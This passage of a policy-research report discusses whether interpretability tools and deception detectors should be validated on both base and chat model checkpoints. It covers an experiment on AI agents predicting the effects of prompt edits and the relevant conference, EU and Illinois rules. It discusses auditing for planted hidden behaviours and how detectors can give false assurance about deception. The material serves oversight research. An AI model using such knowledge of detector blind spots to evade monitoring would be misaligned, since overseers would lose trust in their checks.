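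A better way to test the two-checkpoint requirement would be to plant a behaviour in a chat model and search for it with both a tool built on the base model and one built on the chat model. The measured difference in detection rates would replace the assumed fall from 90% to 50%. Researchers would need to repeat this with several behaviours and several planting methods. Both rates would probably be higher than for naturally occurring problems, which may leave fewer traces.

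### The right checkpoint is not enough

Karvonen, who also led *SAEBench*, and his colleagues wanted to know whether tools that succeed in auditing games can also help explain behaviour that nobody planted. They started from real conversations, looked for surprising responses, and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B-IT gave the wrong range for a short piece of code that picks a random number. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigators renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

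Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The researchers ran the edits to get the right answers, counting a change as substantial if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points and as not substantial if it moved by at most 15. The agent worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five uses of one interpretability tool.

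The tools were an activation oracle, an SAE, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words. On Gemma, the SAE came from *Gemma Scope 2*, and the natural-language autoencoder had been released for that chat model, so a mismatch between base and chat models probably doesn't explain poor results.

The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, with two other AI agents as a check on the result.

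| Information available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either. The researchers varied the number of tool uses and tokens per use, and had another AI model try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, but found no gain.

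The agents did use the tools' output, often unhelpfully. When the natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80% of the time. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour, but rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, which roughly cancelled the loss.

In one case, Gemma invented a story about an actor's charity work because it misread a headline saying that he "gave the crew" more than expected. The tool's description of the activation at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the agent concluded that changing the word wouldn't matter, but changing it removed the charity story. An auditor makes the same mistake when they treat a tool's failure to mention deception as evidence that there is none.

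The descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. An AI judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, or that current tools fail to extract it.

This is strong evidence against relying on these tools to explain a particular response, but weaker evidence against using them to search for a hidden problem. An auditor searching for a problem may not know what to look for, whereas the agent in this study already had a proposed cause to judge. The study also excluded steering, because an agent allowed to steer the model could have approximated the experiment it was supposed to predict. Steering gave the most convincing results in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

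Tools might still be useful for suggesting explanations nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped researchers find the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for their five best guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Auditors can run the same kind of comparison by giving one investigator only the transcripts and another the transcripts and the tool, then counting the confirmed problems that only the second finds.

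## Should testing on both checkpoints be required?

Requiring tests on both checkpoints makes most sense for a new method or a tool published for a whole model family. In a safety audit, testing on the released model is essential, and a base-model result is at most a useful control. Existing conference, EU and state rules call for sound evidence in general terms but don't require testing interpretability tools on either checkpoint.

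### Four possible rules

A conference, benchmark or regulator could choose between at least four rules:

- The both-checkpoints rule applies the two-checkpoint requirement to every claim that a tool works.
- The deployed-only rule requires a test on the chat model that people use, and nothing else.
- The naming rule accepts a test on any checkpoint, provided the claim names it.
- The graded rule asks for more evidence as more depends on the claim.

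The graded rule needs defined levels, and one workable version has three. A research result needs a test on one named checkpoint. A method or tool recommended for general use needs a test on both. A developer or auditor who cites a tool in a decision to release a model must measure the tool's detection and false-alarm rates on the exact checkpoint to be released, and use the base model only as a control.

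| Rule | A paper would contain | A benchmark entry would contain | An audit report would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkpoints | Scores on the base and chat models, with a native tool for each | Two separate scores for each method | Scores on the base and released models, wherever the tool came from |
| Deployed only | Scores on the chat model, in its template | One score, on a chat model | Detection and false-alarm rates on the released model |
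| Naming | The checkpoint behind each claim | The checkpoint the tool came from and the one it ran on | The checkpoint behind each cited result, and how it differs from the released one |
| Graded | One named checkpoint, or both if the authors recommend the tool for general use | Both, if the benchmark claims to rank methods in general | Rates on the released model, confirmed cases, and a base-model control where it helps |

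Under the naming rule, a benchmark entry needs to name both the checkpoint a tool came from and the checkpoint it ran on, because the two may differ. The unlearning score in *SAEBench* apparently came from a base-model SAE running on a chat model, which readers would have known if the paper had named both.

### Arguments for testing both

Researchers reuse tools built for base models on chat models, often because nothing else is available. Farrell and colleagues did so with Gemma Scope, and AxBench almost certainly did too. If the people who publish a tool test it once on the chat model, every later user benefits.

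Testing a method on one chat model is useful even though it can't show that the method works on all of them, because a failure would warn later users. Those users would still have to test the tool themselves, since a good result on one model family is weak evidence about the next, as the SAE swaps on Mistral and Gemma showed.

A base result also helps to explain a poor score on the chat model. Suppose a truthfulness probe reaches only 70% accuracy on a chat model. If it scored 95% on the base model, post-training or the chat format probably weakened it. If it scored 70% there too, the probe was weak from the start, as was the refusal direction from the Llama base model. This matters most to people who want to repair the tool or study post-training, while an auditor can reject a detector on its chat score alone.

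Requiring both scores would also stop authors from reporting only the better one. Du and colleagues' Llama probe for statements about cities did much better on the Instruct model than on the base model it came from, so an author free to report either score would have an obvious reason to pick the Instruct one. Committing to one checkpoint would prevent this with half the testing, but only if the authors published that commitment before the experiment.

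### Arguments against testing both

An audit concerns the model that people will use. If that is the chat model, a detector that works on it but fails on the base model is still good for the audit, yet a rule requiring it to pass on both would reject it. The base model is a good control for whether a probe is only responding to the text, which is a reason to run it in some audits but not to require the detector to pass a test there.

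Some behaviours hardly exist before post-training. If the rule accepted "not applicable" as a result for the base model, it would have to require evidence, such as the number of prompts tried and how often the behaviour appeared. Otherwise authors could use the exemption to avoid any inconvenient test.

When a developer withholds the base weights, as with Qwen 3 32B, a strict rule would stop outside researchers from making any claim about the model. An exemption would fix that, but a study of Llama 3.1, whose developer released both versions, would then need twice as many tests as a study of Qwen 3 32B. Some researchers would choose the model that requires less work. With a label such as "tested on the chat model only", readers would at least know which studies had used the exemption.

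Testing on both checkpoints adds little work for a small research group evaluating a probe, but a lot for one evaluating a new way of training SAEs, which takes days of extra computing even on a small model. A group with a fixed budget would have to cut something else, perhaps repeat runs or a second model family. That could make its evidence worse overall, since *SAEBench*'s rankings changed between two base models of different families and sizes.

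A cheaper compromise is to test a method on the base version of one model family and the chat version of another. This covers more kinds of model for the same money, but if the method fails on one of them, nobody can tell whether the family or the post-training was responsible.

### Weak points of the other rules

The deployed-only rule matches what the public cares about, but it would exclude a lot of useful research, including all work on models without a chat version, such as GPT-2. Researchers who study what a model learns in pretraining have no reason to test a chat model. The rule would be reasonable if it covered only claims about deployed models, but then it would not improve claims about methods.

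It also assumes there is one deployed checkpoint. Companies update their models, and some offer several versions built on the same base. Results can differ between such versions, as they did for honesty steering on Olmo 3, so a developer would need to report exactly which version it tested and repeat the test after an update.

Everybody can follow the naming rule, since it takes almost no effort and requires no access to unreleased weights, and a reviewer can check compliance in minutes. But the rule produces no new evidence. A developer could state that it had validated a detector only on the base model and still rely on a clean result from the chat model, with the same risk of false assurance. An expert might discount that result correctly, but most readers of a release report couldn't judge how much to discount it.

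The graded rule applies the strictest tests where a mistake would do the most harm. But a tool's developers can't control how others use it, and a probe published as a small research result could be used in an audit a year later. Whoever relies on the tool, in this case the auditor, should therefore be responsible for meeting the higher standard.

Someone also has to decide which level applies. A company has a reason to call its detector "exploratory" while still citing the clean result in its case for release. If deleting the result from the report would weaken that case, the company is relying on the detector and should have to meet the highest level.

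### A new SAE architecture

Suppose a university group designs a new type of SAE and wants to claim that it beats Matryoshka SAEs. If testing on both checkpoints were required, the group would have to train its SAEs on gemma-2-2b and gemma-2-2b-it. It would also have to train Matryoshka SAEs on gemma-2-2b-it, at least until a benchmark maintainer supplies a shared set.

The deployed-only rule would be worse here because the existing comparison SAEs, which were trained on the base model, would be useless for the claim. The naming rule would let the group report that its SAEs beat Matryoshka on the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which is accurate and still worth publishing. The graded rule would allow the same paper but require chat results before the group recommended its design for chat models or for SAEs in general. That seems the right balance for now, though the case for requiring both checkpoints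 will become much stronger once comparison SAEs for a chat model exist.

### A public truthfulness probe

Suppose a researcher builds a truthfulness probe on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and releases it publicly. Testing it on both official versions takes little work, so the both-checkpoints rule is easy to justify. The naming rule would allow the researcher to publish only the base-model score, which might discourage people who want to use the probe on the Instruct model, even if it works better on that model.

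None of the rules can make the researcher's test cover every user. A company might fine-tune Llama on its own customer conversations and want to use the probe on the result, a third model that the researcher has never seen. The company has to run its own test, in its own chat format, and check that the probe's cut-off still gives an acceptable number of false alarms. The researcher can make this easier by publishing the labelled statements and code along with the probe, so that the company can train a probe on its own model for comparison.

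### A deception detector in a release decision

In the last case, a developer reports that a deception detector found nothing in a model and cites this as a reason to release the model. The naming rule is too weak here, because a detector tested only on the base model would satisfy it as long as the report mentioned which model was tested.

Requiring tests on both checkpoints would include the essential test, on the deployed model, but add a base-model test of doubtful value. The base model may not deceive anyone in the relevant sense, so the developer would either report "not applicable" or spend time producing artificial cases. Requiring a test only on the deployed model would keep the essential test but leave out the base model as a control.

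The graded rule would require confirmed cases of deception on the released model, which the developer may not have. The developer could plant some, though these are probably easier to detect than naturally occurring ones. If it can't measure a detection rate, it should state that the rate is unknown and make the case for release without relying on the clean result. If it trains the model further after the test, it should repeat the test.

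### What benchmarks and conferences could do

Benchmark maintainers could act soonest because they can add a chat model without anyone's permission. *MIB* already reports its scores by task and model, so a chat version would be one more column. A maintainer could also leave a method out of the general ranking until its authors submit scores on both the base and chat models.

Conferences have more influence over papers. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. According to the checklist, authors' claims should match their results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize". NeurIPS (2022) used the same sentence four years earlier. Under the current checklist, authors should also consider the scope of their claims, for example if they "only tested on a few datasets or with a few runs". These examples don't include testing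 on a single model or checkpoint.

Under the checklist, authors who use existing models, code or data should state "which version of the asset you're using". An interpretability paper that identifies its model only as "Llama 3.1 8B" arguably falls short of that. But answering "no" to an item is generally not grounds for rejection, and authors can cite heavy compute requirements as a reason for leaving out error bars. They could presumably give the same reason for skipping a second checkpoint. The checklist doesn't mention interpretability tools or the difference between base and chat models.

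NeurIPS has a separate track for papers on evaluations and datasets. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in this track to check that dataset authors state "what specific evaluative claims their dataset supports, under what assumptions those claims hold". For benchmarks, reviewers judge the task design, whether the benchmark allows reliable comparisons between methods, and whether another team could rerun it. The instructions for benchmark papers don't mention interpretability or checkpoints either.

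These reviewing rules could still encourage testing on both checkpoints. Reviewers may count a paper as original for "showing how different evaluation assumptions lead to different scientific conclusions", even if it proposes no new method. A group that ran *SAEBench* on a chat model and found a different ranking would have a strong case for originality. Rewarding such papers might produce more evidence than adding a checklist item that authors can answer with "no".

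### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. It covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, and its chairs assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to those obligations. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate their models with "high scientific and technical rigour", a standard with three parts.

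Internal validity means results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. A company can show this with, for example, large enough samples, repeat runs under different conditions and controls for misleading correlations. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. External validity means a result can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment".

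The chapter doesn't set a standard for validating interpretability tools or require a test on the base model. But a company that cited a deception detector in its evaluation would have trouble showing external validity if it had measured the detector's accuracy only on the base model. So the most natural reading favours testing on the released model over testing on both.

Several other provisions bear on the question:

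- Evaluation teams should have access, where appropriate, to "model activations, gradients, logits" and to the version with the fewest safety measures. The chapter's example is a "helpful-only" version, not a base model.
- Companies must report how evaluation scores compare across versions of a model. They could add a base model to that comparison, but the chapter doesn't tell them to.
- If further post-training materially undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable, it has to update its report. For a deliberate change to a model on the market, it must finish the new assessment before making the change available.
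- When a company's case depends on a safety measure, it has to test how far the measure works as planned, including against people who try to defeat it. A probe that monitors live conversations would probably count as such a measure.

The chapter also makes the depth of scrutiny "proportionate to the systemic risks", which is close to the idea behind the graded rule. It lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, so a company might argue that a detector tested before the last round of training needs no new test. The provision on post-training gives regulators a good answer, but only if they notice that the checkpoint has changed.

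### Standards bodies and researchers

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US government's standards institute, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". NIST asked for comments on a draft set of voluntary practices by the end of March 2026. The draft covers automated benchmarks that measure what language models do, which is a different task from checking a tool that reads activations.

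NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on automated evaluations in July. The document excludes "how evaluators should build their own evaluations" and the interpretation of results. A rule about checkpoints would affect both, since it would govern how researchers set up a test and what they can conclude from it.

Some researchers have argued for stricter validation, but their arguments are for better tests in general and don't support a two-checkpoint requirement. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) complained that "no standards exist to date" to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose AI. They proposed four aims: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The EU chapter requires the first three. They were writing about evaluations of AI models, not of interpretability tools.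 In interpretability, Chanin recommends dropping two of *SAEBench*'s metrics, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad want truthfulness probes to handle statements that are neither true nor false.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed the state's AI safety bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, developers of the largest models will have to hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), calls this a compliance audit, so the auditor's checks will be limited to compliance.

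The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have access to people with technical expertise in AI safety. Their reports must describe the audit's methodology and the information they reviewed. The audit provisions don't mention interpretability, base models or checkpoints. The Act's definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together, so for this purpose it treats all the stages as one model.

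The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which includes following its own published safety framework. If the framework commits the developer to testing detectors on the released checkpoint, the auditor can check that it did so, but a framework that doesn't mention detectors contains no such commitment to check. The Act gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work but doesn't specify whether that includes model weights, so an auditor who wanted to run a base model might have to argue for access.

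The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer might struggle to rely on that exception if it cited a clean result from a detector it knew had never been tested on the released model, but no court has yet considered this reading.

A standards body could change what Illinois auditors check without an amendment to the law. Each large developer must describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If NIST or a similar body published a standard for validating interpretability tools, developers would have to explain how they dealt with it, and auditors could compare that explanation with what the developers did.

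Other governments may follow Illinois. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers, and a Virginia law that requires state officials to study a similar system. A licensing body could decide what evidence is adequate for a detector and hold every auditor it licenses to that standard. It would also be better placed than a conference to make a closed developer provide its base model in the few audits that need it.
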